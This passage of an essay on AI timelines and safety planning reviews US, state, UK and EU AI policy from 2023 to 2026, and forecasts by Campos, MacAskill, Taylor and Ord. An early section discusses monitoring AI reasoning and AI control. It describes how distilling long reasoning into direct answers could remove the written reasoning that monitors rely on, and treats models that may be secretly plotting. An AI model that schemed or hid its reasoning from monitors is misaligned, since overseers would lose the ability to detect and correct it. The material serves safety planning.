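Those time spans come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems do more of it, new methods may come faster. METR's estimate implied that progress at Anthropic had sped up to 1.7 times its historical rate. A training stage that used to last two years before changing substantially would last about 14 months at that speed, and about ten weeks at ten times the historical rate. These figures assume that how long a method lasts depends only on the amount of research done. But experiments also need chips and time, and AI systems doing research might mostly refine the training methods that produced them, because improvements to those methods are easy to measure.

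Ord's essay gives an example of very fast progress with no change of method. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go by repeating two steps. A network used a long search to choose better moves than it could find without one, and then it learned to pick those moves without searching. After about 1,160 rounds in 40 days, it played far better than any human with search, and at roughly a professional's level without it.

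Developers might do the same with language models by having a model reason at length, then training a new one to give the same answers directly. Ord noted in October 2025 that no lab seemed to have done this successfully. If one did, the training method could stay the same for years while each round removed written reasoning that monitors rely on.

Hobbhahn's plan from January 2025 already allowed for this. He wanted developers to accept up to twice the usual cost, or five times in high-stakes uses, to keep reasoning legible and honest. Monitoring would be the main defence for as long as that worked. After that, developers would rely mainly on control, which means assuming that the model may be secretly plotting and limiting what it can do. He recommended developing both from the start. Someone who had followed this advice would have lost less when Astra appeared than someone who had worked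 only on reading chains of thought.

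## Which governing actors: Washington, the states and London, 2023-2026

Developers may ignore a good safety technique, and governments are among the few outsiders that could make them adopt it. A plan that relies on a government depends on predictions about the institution, the people in office and the policies in force. The US presidency, Congress and the state of California will almost certainly still have power over AI companies in 2035, but the people in charge of them change every few years. A policy may end within months or outlast the person who made it by decades.

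A student's knowledge of how Congress writes technology law will stay useful as long as Congress lasts, but the trust a lobbyist has spent a year winning from one president's staff is useful only if those people stay and keep control of AI policy.

### A prediction that governments would do little

In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Campos gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effects if AGI came before 2030. He thought advocates would first have to change public opinion, and that a shift large enough to move the US government would probably take more than seven years. His example of a strong measure was forcing developers to isolate their best models from other computers during training. In the comments he added a looser example, requiring anyone who trains a model to follow set procedures or apply set tests.

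Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, replied that if anyone came near advanced AI, governments would be "a central player in shaping its development and deployment". He compared AI to cyber weapons. Private firms did much of the development of those weapons, but states paid for it, directed it and carried out the largest attacks, although people in the late 1990s and 2000s had expected the private sector to lead. Belfield thought AI could follow the same pattern before 2030 without a government programme on the scale of Apollo.

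Campos answered with a rough theory of politics: officials have room to be ambitious when few people care about a subject, but once many people care, a government does the least that will satisfy voters and the main interest groups. He expected many people to care about AI. He made a partial exception for the European Union, which he considered less tied to voters' daily worries.

Belfield and Campos disagreed less than it seems. Belfield predicted that governments would be heavily involved, and Campos predicted that their involvement wouldn't do much to prevent a catastrophe. Campos even worried that governments would pay AI companies to go faster.

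### Biden's order and its repeal

In October 2022 the main White House document on AI was a set of non-binding principles, mostly about issues like discrimination and privacy. Few people then would have predicted that the president would be asking companies about dangerous models a year later. ChatGPT came out that November, and in July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. Eight more, including Nvidia and Cohere, joined that September, according to a White House announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

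On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. The order wasn't strong in Campos's sense, because developers didn't have to pass any tests. It came less than a year after his post, so he was right about how much the government would require but probably underestimated how soon it would act.

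At a rally in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. The last forecasts before the November election were close to even, so someone planning around the order could have given it roughly a 50% chance of lasting beyond January 2025 without special knowledge of AI policy. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it.

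The government kept a staff for testing AI models after Biden's order ended. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute the week Biden signed the order, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models in 2026. An expert in measuring dangerous abilities could have worked there under both presidents, but someone who specialized in the order's reporting rules would have had to find a new subject.

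### California, New York and the attempts to override them

On 29 September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut the models down. Major AI companies and several prominent Democrats had opposed it. Exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates frontier AI, so anyone who had taken the veto as a sign that California would leave frontier AI alone for years would have been wrong.

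State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he would work with the legislature on another approach, and he asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 dropped the most disputed requirements. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns about such risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anyone who kept working with Wiener and Newsom after the veto had chosen the right people, though a detailed plan for enforcing SB 1047 would have been wasted.

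New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Nobody had introduced the bill a year earlier. An observer in late 2024 could have predicted that some large state would try to regulate frontier AI, but had little reason to pick New York.

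State laws are harder to remove than presidential orders. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, but SB 53 will stay in force unless California's legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to block enforcement of most of them for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. That November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating the idea again. This attempt also failed, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

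The White House then asked Congress for a law that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, as summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for only three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, noted that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. That could matter a good deal for planning, because a later president can't repeal a law alone.

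Congress had not passed an override of state AI laws by December 2026. An observer in November 2025 might reasonably have expected one within twelve months, because one party held the presidency and both chambers and was making its second attempt in a year. In September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Predicting that Congress would do nothing has worked well so far, as the no-change rule did in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But a plan that relies on the state laws needs Congress to keep leaving them alone.

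### The White House Accord

Trump's position has changed more than Congress's. In mid-2025 his administration's AI plan mostly aimed to remove obstacles for AI companies, so few people would have expected the federal government to check new models before release. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if their developers agree. Newsday reported that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy would make the United States lose its technological edge. Even an adviser with excellent White House contacts might have concluded in late May that he had abandoned the idea.

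People outside government also had trouble preparing for the new reviews. On 9 September, three months after the order, a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish the framework behind the reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page, deliberately light-touch agreement that followed a run of alarming safety failures. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

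The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. New York's law, which carries fines, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the first deadline.

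In September 2025, Trump's statements alone gave little reason to expect this, and the Biden period was a better guide. Five of the Accord's six signers had made voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023, including testing by outside experts before release, and the sixth, xAI, was only founded that year. Preparing companies for outside testing was therefore useful under both presidents, even though the agreements' names and the officials running them changed.

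Those officials can change within one presidency. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated the deadlines. A year earlier he was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, and few people seeking contacts in AI policy would have started with him. Michael Kratsios, who also attended the meeting, has run the White House science office since early 2025, so contacts with his staff would have stayed useful longer.

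### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans, for a total of at least 54, and won about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Few people had thought this possible in March. The war with Iran, high prices and Trump's falling popularity changed the race, and by the eve of the election one leading forecast gave Democrats an 80.1% chance of winning the Senate. A planner who waited until then to prepare for a Democratic Senate had about two months before the new Congress met.

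The new Democratic majority can't pass AI laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. So until January 2029, a federal AI law will almost certainly need some Republican votes and Trump's agreement. Democrats can hold hearings, demand documents and block a bill that would override state laws and offer little in return. Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe are possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

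An adviser who had worked only with Republican committee chairs has lost much of the benefit of that work. One way to reduce this risk is to work on proposals with sponsors in both parties, such as the Obernolte-Trahan draft. These may be more likely to survive a change of majority, though they are usually harder to agree on.

### London and Brussels

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. MeriTalk says the summit's declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. Few people would have predicted the new name a year earlier. The change mattered to researchers who studied bias, but the institute, which has worked under three prime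 ministers, kept testing models for dangerous abilities. In 2026 it examined Kimi K3 with its American counterpart.

British legislation has been less dependable. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2026. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter reported in December, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that Burnham wants international principles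 before a British bill.

In November 2025 Burnham was mayor of Greater Manchester and wasn't in Parliament. Britain's position has changed too. In February 2025, under another Labour prime minister, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Someone who wanted to shape British policy two years ahead would have done better to build expertise the institute needed than to guess who would be prime minister or what he would propose.

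The compact can't do much about the three leading developers without American support. At a February 2026 summit in New Delhi, Kratsios argued for rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration stressed voluntary, industry-led measures, so the United States may be more likely to agree to a compact of voluntary principles than to a treaty.

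The EU's AI Act shows that a law's deadlines can change after it passes. Belfield expected the Act to pass in 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Most rules for "high-risk" uses, such as in hiring or policing, were also due in August 2026. But only nine months before that deadline, when companies may already have hired staff to meet it, the Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

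### Scoring the 70%

Campos's prediction holds so far. No national government requires the leading developers to isolate their models during training or pass set tests before they may train or release them. American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese developers can use, but don't set safety rules for training. The EU comes closest to meeting his looser definition, because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. But the EU isn't a national government, and Campos had allowed that it might be more ambitious.

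His theory of politics was also fairly accurate. AI became a major public issue in 2026, and the president's main response was a one-page voluntary agreement. The state laws fit it less well, since California and New York passed binding rules while many people were paying attention. But those rules mostly require disclosure, which is far weaker than what he meant by "strong".

Belfield was right that governments would matter. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A few weeks later the government offered to examine new models before release. This resembles his account of cyber weapons, in which companies do the work and the state becomes one of their most important customers, but it doesn't yet show the state directing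 what they build.

Campos had proposed a sharper test of government involvement: whether a government would spend over $1 billion in one year on a joint project with an AI company to speed up research towards AGI. If Belfield thought this more likely than not, Campos would put more effort into national policy. The best-known American contracts fall short in both amount and purpose. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total, for military uses of AI.

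Three years remain before 2030, and Campos's 70% forecast against a strong measure still allows for one. A serious accident could persuade Trump to sign one. An advocate could accept the forecast and still work on national policy, because a 30% chance of a measure that prevents a catastrophe would be very valuable. Campos also accepted that preventing a harmful law or a reckless government project could be valuable even if no strong safety law ever passes.

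### Counting in presidential terms

In his Forethought essay, Ord writes that Kokotajlo's forecast gives expert-level AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later terms. Ord imagines a policymaker summing up the forecast as "next year, or it could be 6 presidential terms from now".

A plan that works only with the present administration therefore had a 28% chance of being relevant when such AI arrives. If Republicans have an even chance of holding the White House in any later term, a plan that needs a Republican president has a chance of

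0.28 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.64.

A plan that needs only a president willing to listen, from either party, could be relevant in any term. So contacts with Republican policy experts who might serve under several presidents are more valuable than contacts with one president's personal staff, if both are equally easy to make. Clayton's sudden importance suggests that even 28% is too high for a plan that depends on a single official.

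The work also has to finish while the officials it is meant for can still use it. A two-year project that begins in December 2026 will end about six weeks before the next inauguration, when they may already be looking for other jobs. A planner can't reasonably make up for this by guessing who will run AI policy in 2031, because Tetlock found that expert political forecasts fell towards chance by about five years out.

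The case for planning around one administration depends heavily on whose forecast one uses. Kokotajlo's group has since raised its estimate to between 35% and 65% for the period before 2028 alone. Ord gives only about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, which is roughly when the term ends. On his numbers, there is about a 90% chance that transformative AI won't arrive in time for a plan that needs this administration. Such a plan could still do some good by creating an agency or a law that later presidents keep.

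### Four roles a government might take

A plan can allow for several possible presidents and still assume only one kind of government involvement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes four roles governments might take and lists about 400 research questions. The table gives Barnett and Scher's own ratings of the risks in each scenario. "Lock-in" means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

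| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Leave development to companies, with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | The US races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
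| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour the last scenario and think the other three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Someone more optimistic about controlling advanced AI would rate a national project less harshly. People who reject the ratings can still use the four roles for planning.

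In December 2026, the world is still mostly Light-Touch, as it was when they wrote. They doubted this could last, because they expected governments to become more involved as AI gained military and economic importance. The classified-network agreements and pre-release reviews are steps in that direction, but companies still decide what to train and when.

From 2023 to 2026 the presidency changed parties, but the government's role changed little, since both Biden and Trump relied largely on voluntary commitments. That role could next change under the same president, as in Jurkovic's scenario of a government lockdown. An adviser with friends in both parties would be well placed whichever party won an election, but if she had worked only on voluntary audits, she might have little to offer a national project.

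Suppose there is a 60% chance that companies are still in charge when transformative AI arrives, and that her work on audits is useful only in that case. Another project would help in three of the four scenarios, which have a combined chance of 90%. The second project is the better choice if it does more than two thirds as much good when it works as the audit work does, because 0.6/0.9 is about 0.67.

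Protecting model weights from theft looks like such a project. Under Light-Touch it keeps dangerous models from criminals, in a national project it protects the American lead, and in a halt it stops others from continuing with stolen models. Under Threat of Sabotage, however, Barnett and Scher explain that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival countries to see one another's progress and interfere with it. Very good security could make that arrangement collapse.

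Measuring what models can do and tracking how much computing power each developer has would help in all four scenarios. A regulator needs this information, a national project needs it to judge its lead, and rival countries need it to know whether a threat of sabotage is working. Under a halt, inspectors would need to know where the chips are to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training.

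Barnett and Scher want countries to build the means to halt AI development before they agree that a halt is necessary. The current White House rejects global governance, so a diplomat seeking a treaty may have to wait for another president, or for an accident that changes the current president's mind. An engineer can start now on ways for inspectors to verify what a data centre is doing, and would need a president's support only when the method was ready to use.

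## Is work aimed at short timelines worth more? MacAskill and Taylor's estimate, 2026

Knowledge of today's companies and officials is most useful if powerful AI arrives while they are still in charge. This seems to favour preparing for an early arrival, but the work also needs time to take effect, and its value depends on what kind of future it helps to save. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor's Forethought note of January 2026 compares three cases in which AI systems do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

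MacAskill and Taylor compared the leverage of each case, meaning the expected good that an effort does if that case turns out to be real. Leverage leaves out how likely the case is, so a case can have high leverage and still deserve little attention because it is very unlikely.

### The world at each date

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Very likely one of today's American leaders | Probably American, perhaps a newcomer or a government project | American or Chinese, about equally likely |
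| Use of AI | Limited outside software | Widespread for about a decade | Deeply built into the economy and society |
| Progress once AI does the research | Very fast | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

In the 2027 case, the US government hasn't put major money into safety research. The safety community is fairly rich because of its investments in AI companies, but it can't spend most of the money usefully in time. By 2035 AI may have gone through a "winter", a period of disappointment and falling investment. By 2045 the safety community has had almost 20 more years to learn and save, though it may lack good ways to spend the money if the field is crowded or the leading developers are Chinese.

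MacAskill and Taylor expect slower progress in the later cases, partly because of how AI could speed up its own development, which is by writing better software, designing better chips or helping to produce more of them. Software is the quickest of these to improve and probably the first that AI will take over, so an early burst of progress would come mainly from software. Also, if each improvement is hard or expensive, AI will both arrive later and improve more slowly afterwards. Slower progress would give institutions more warning of problems and more time to use AI systems to solve them.

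### What existing contacts are worth

The AI safety community's close ties to the leading American companies are most useful if transformative AI arrives early. If those companies build it, they are more likely to adopt the community's safety techniques and to take its less common concerns seriously, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. The field is also less crowded now, so one group can more easily have influence.

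In the later cases, a government is more likely to control the leading project. MacAskill and Taylor think safety advocates would find the leaders of such a project harder to reach than company managers are now, even with extra years to make political contacts. Cook's guess about how fast influence over developers fades implies that contacts nobody renewed would have about three quarters of their value left at the end of 2027, but only about a tenth at the end of 2035.

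Even someone without contacts, such as an outside researcher who tests techniques on published models, can target their work more precisely if AI arrives soon. *Timelines to what?*, a post published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), credits this argument to Ryan Greenblatt.

### Two kinds of impact

MacAskill and Taylor divide the good that people can do into two kinds. Takeover impact comes from making AI systems less likely to seize control from humans. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future if AI doesn't seize control, for example by preventing a few people from using AI to stage a coup.

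A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding a takeover, and *K* the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale where a takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *K*. If an effort changes *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₀ to *K*₁, the gain is

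*P*₁*K*₁ − *P*₀*K*₀ = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first product is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. If *P* rises from 0.80 to 0.82 and *K* rises from 0.20 to 0.21, takeover impact is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 and trajectory impact is 0.82 × 0.01 = 0.0082. The total gain is 0.0122.

Each kind of impact is a product because it depends on the other problem also going well. Preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules forever, and a plan for sharing power fairly achieves nothing if AI takes over first. Arguments for focusing on short timelines usually consider only how much people can reduce the risk, which is the first factor in the first product. MacAskill and Taylor thought people had neglected the second factor, the value of the future they would be saving.

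Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses nearly the same model to compare the two kinds of work. If *P* is 80% and *K* is 10%, adding one percentage point to *K* does eight times as much good as adding the same to *P*. But improving *K* may be much harder, so this doesn't settle which to work on. A single company can pay for research on preventing AI takeover, whereas rules about AI rights or the use of space would probably need laws and international agreements.

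### Estimating the value of the future

To estimate *K* for each date, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future. In their model, such a future requires four things over roughly the next century:

1. Power doesn't become so concentrated that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.
2. No other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a great-power war, wrecks civilisation or does lasting damage to its values.
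3. Enough people with influence have values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection.
4. People don't fix their values too early or fall for corrupting ideas, and groups with different values manage to make deals with one another.

Each probability assumes that AI hasn't taken over and that the earlier conditions hold, so the four can be multiplied. A fifth term covers the chance of a near-best future once all four conditions hold. The note sets it to 1 for every date, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Taylor's estimate for 2027 is

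0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21.

The 0.76 comes from a smaller calculation. Taylor put the risk of a coup at 22% if the United States dominates and the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50% if China does. She gave the United States an 85% chance of dominating and China a 10% chance, so the total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves 0.76.

| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
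|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or dealmaking | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The note gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 total and 0.043 for MacAskill's, but the inputs multiply to 0.157 and 0.042. The correction doesn't change either author's ranking, which puts 2035 first and 2045 last.

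Taylor's totals for 2027 are about four to five times MacAskill's, mainly because they disagree about values. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism (the view that one should produce as much well-being as possible) have values good enough to lead to a near-best future. A reader who rejects that idea would probably use a much higher number in the third row.

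The choice of which date to prepare for depends only on the ratio between the values of the two futures. By the note's figures, the 2035 future is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much as the 2027 future for Taylor, and 0.068/0.044, or about 1.54 times as much, for MacAskill. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore favour 2027 only if they could reduce the risk in that year by at least 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points for every point they could reduce it in 2035.

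This rule treats the two dates as equally likely. If someone thinks the 2035 case is twice as likely, they need to be able to reduce the risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 as in 2035.

### Researchers, funders and people improving the future

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately would meet the 30% to 50% condition. They advise these people to concentrate on short timelines. The risk of a takeover is probably higher in the early case, so there is more risk to reduce, and fewer governments and philanthropists will have had time to start working on it.

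The end of 2027 was 23 months away when the note appeared and is now about 13 months away. Someone who still has to spend nine months learning the subject would have had 14 months left for useful work then, but has only about four now. For direct work on takeover risk, the note recommends aiming towards the shorter end of a range of two to ten years, so someone starting in December 2026 could follow that advice by preparing for 2028 or 2029.

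Money is harder to use quickly. In the early case, skilled people would be scarce, and a funder would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the deadline. New organisations have to hire and train staff, and experienced researchers can supervise only so many newcomers. With more time, a funder can expand promising projects gradually. If progress is slow enough, there may also be a long period in which people can use AI systems that do research as well as humans, and keep them under control. A funder could then pay for as many as the work needed, without recruiting and training each one. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on cases closer to 2035.

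The supply of people and money would also grow. The note gives a historical growth rate of 10% to 25% a year for the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work. At those rates, resources would grow about two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But such growth can reverse. The community's committed funds in 2021 included $16.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022.

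MacAskill and Taylor think shares in AI companies are most valuable if AI arrives soon, since a later AI winter or a new competitor could make their price crash. Funders who hold these shares would therefore have the most money in the case where it is hardest to spend well. They could reduce this problem by selling some shares early and paying to train researchers now.

Some political spending also takes a long time to have an effect. A candidate for a state legislature or a junior national office could become much more influential by 2035 or 2045, but probably not by 2027.

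MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover focus on longer timelines, such as 2045. This work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if timelines are long. More people will have worked on preventing one by then, and slower progress should make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and restrain stronger ones.

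This advantage is limited because *P*, the chance of avoiding a takeover, can't exceed 1. If *P* is 70% in 2027, the same improvement is worth at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much in 2045. Someone who could improve the future by 50% more in the 2027 case, perhaps because they have good contacts at the leading companies, should then prefer 2027 if the two cases are equally likely. MacAskill and Taylor say they don't know at which date people could improve the future most, so this recommendation is less secure than the one for researchers.

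Forethought noted in a 2025 essay that AI safety and AI governance took many years to become established fields, and concluded that work in newer areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away. Researchers have studied some of the relevant dangers, such as AI-assisted coups, in depth only in the last few years, so they may find much better ways to prevent them with another decade of work.

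### How easily the order changes

The appendix's most detailed reasoning is about concentration of power, but the row for it has little effect on the comparison between 2027 and 2035, raising Taylor's total by 5% and MacAskill's by 8%. The last two rows together raise the totals by about 25% and 47%. Taylor calls her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the last one. Even if Taylor removed the risk of an American coup from her 2027 estimate, the total would rise only to 0.26, still below her figure for 2035.

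Changing one of the guesses is enough to reverse the order. Taylor gives a 55% chance of avoiding failures of reflection and dealmaking in the 2035 case, and 40% in the 2045 case, partly because she worries that persuasive ideas made by AI will corrupt people's values. If she were equally worried about 2035, her total for that date would be

0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.20,

just below her 0.21 for 2027. Any figure under about 42% would have this effect. For MacAskill, it would be enough to lower the chance of good enough values in 2035 from 19.5% to 12%, which is a larger change in relative terms.

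MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily put short timelines first. Before doing the calculation, they had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, because an early arrival seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly because a growing chance of Chinese dominance lowered the value of the later cases more than they had realized. Both rank 2035 first, but their agreement isn't strong independent confirmation, since they worked on the note together and shared some of the arguments.

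The advice could hold even if the ranking were wrong. If the 2027 future were worth slightly more than the 2035 one, researchers who can start now would have an even better reason to focus on 2027. Funders might still prefer 2035, because large sums would still be hard to spend quickly. But the note doesn't estimate how much anyone could reduce takeover risk at either date, so deciding whether a researcher meets the 30% to 50% condition takes judgement.

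Using the average value of the future may also be a problem. Forethought's 2025 essay gives the example of a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best one. If badly run, it has a 38% risk and a future worth only 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9% on average. If takeover risk is similarly concentrated in badly run worlds, and more so in the 2027 case than in the 2035 one, a researcher would need an advantage larger than 30% to 50% to favour 2027.

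### Replies and a rival estimate

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* agreed with its direction and thought the community gave far too little priority to medium and long timelines, perhaps because of social biases. In contrast, *Timelines to what?* suggests that the field's current division of effort may be about right, even though the post gives early work much more weight.

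That post starts with the question of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be before or after any particular technical milestone. Greenblatt endorsed a rough split of 15% of decision importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. The post then multiplies the first share by three, because work for the early period is more neglected and easier to target, and divides the last by three. After rescaling, the period before 2029 gets 44% of the weight, 2029 to 2036 gets 43%, and later years get 13%.

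The post applies these weights to a two-year master's degree in public policy that would make someone 40% more effective from 2029 until 2036. Without the adjustment for leverage, the student gives up work worth 15 points and gains 40% of 45 points, or 18, so the degree is slightly better than starting work. With the adjustment, the student gives up 44 points to gain about 17. A multiplier of only 1.2 for early work would make the degree a bad choice. The post takes its multiplier of three from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey, and warns that the numbers may be totally wrong.

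If people can reduce roughly three times as much risk before 2029, that ratio is well above MacAskill and Taylor's threshold of 1.3 to 1.5. Early work would still be about twice as valuable after allowing for the better future in the 2035 case. But it may be wrong to combine the two estimates this way, because the staff who answered the survey may already have taken the value of the future into account.

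In a follow-up, Oscar Delaney, who commented on drafts of the note, leans moderately towards early arrival and suggests preparing for "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which one's forecast gives a 30% chance of powerful AI. That date falls in early 2029 on Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, which gave 28% by January 2029, and somewhere between 2029 and 2038 on Ord's much wider one.

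One of Delaney's reasons is that people who think a catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from AI arriving unusually early. Suppose the risk is 20% if AI arrives in the earliest quarter of someone's forecast and 5% otherwise. The earliest quarter then accounts for 57% of the total risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may instead favor work aimed at a late arrival, because that could be the only case in which extra work has a real chance of succeeding.

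Delaney also points out that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, since anyone who prepares for 2027 and is wrong will have time to choose again. This argument works less well for building a community or negotiating some kinds of treaty, which can take many years of sequential steps. Junior people may also do more good if timelines are long, because they will be more senior by then.

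A commenter on Delaney's post wanted a table that would be easier to act on, with specific projects in the rows, arrival dates in the columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. People who were very unsure about timelines could then look for projects that did well at every date.

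## Tailored or broad work: the exchange over Ord's essay of March 2026

People have to choose projects even when they are very unsure when transformative AI will arrive. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, Toby Ord advises them to plan for every credible date instead of asking whether timelines are short or long. His own forecast has a median of 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away.

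He argues that other people's forecasts should be wide too, first because well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the experts outside it are wrong. His second reason is that many of these experts are unsure themselves. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, thinks expert-level AI might not arrive until after 2050.

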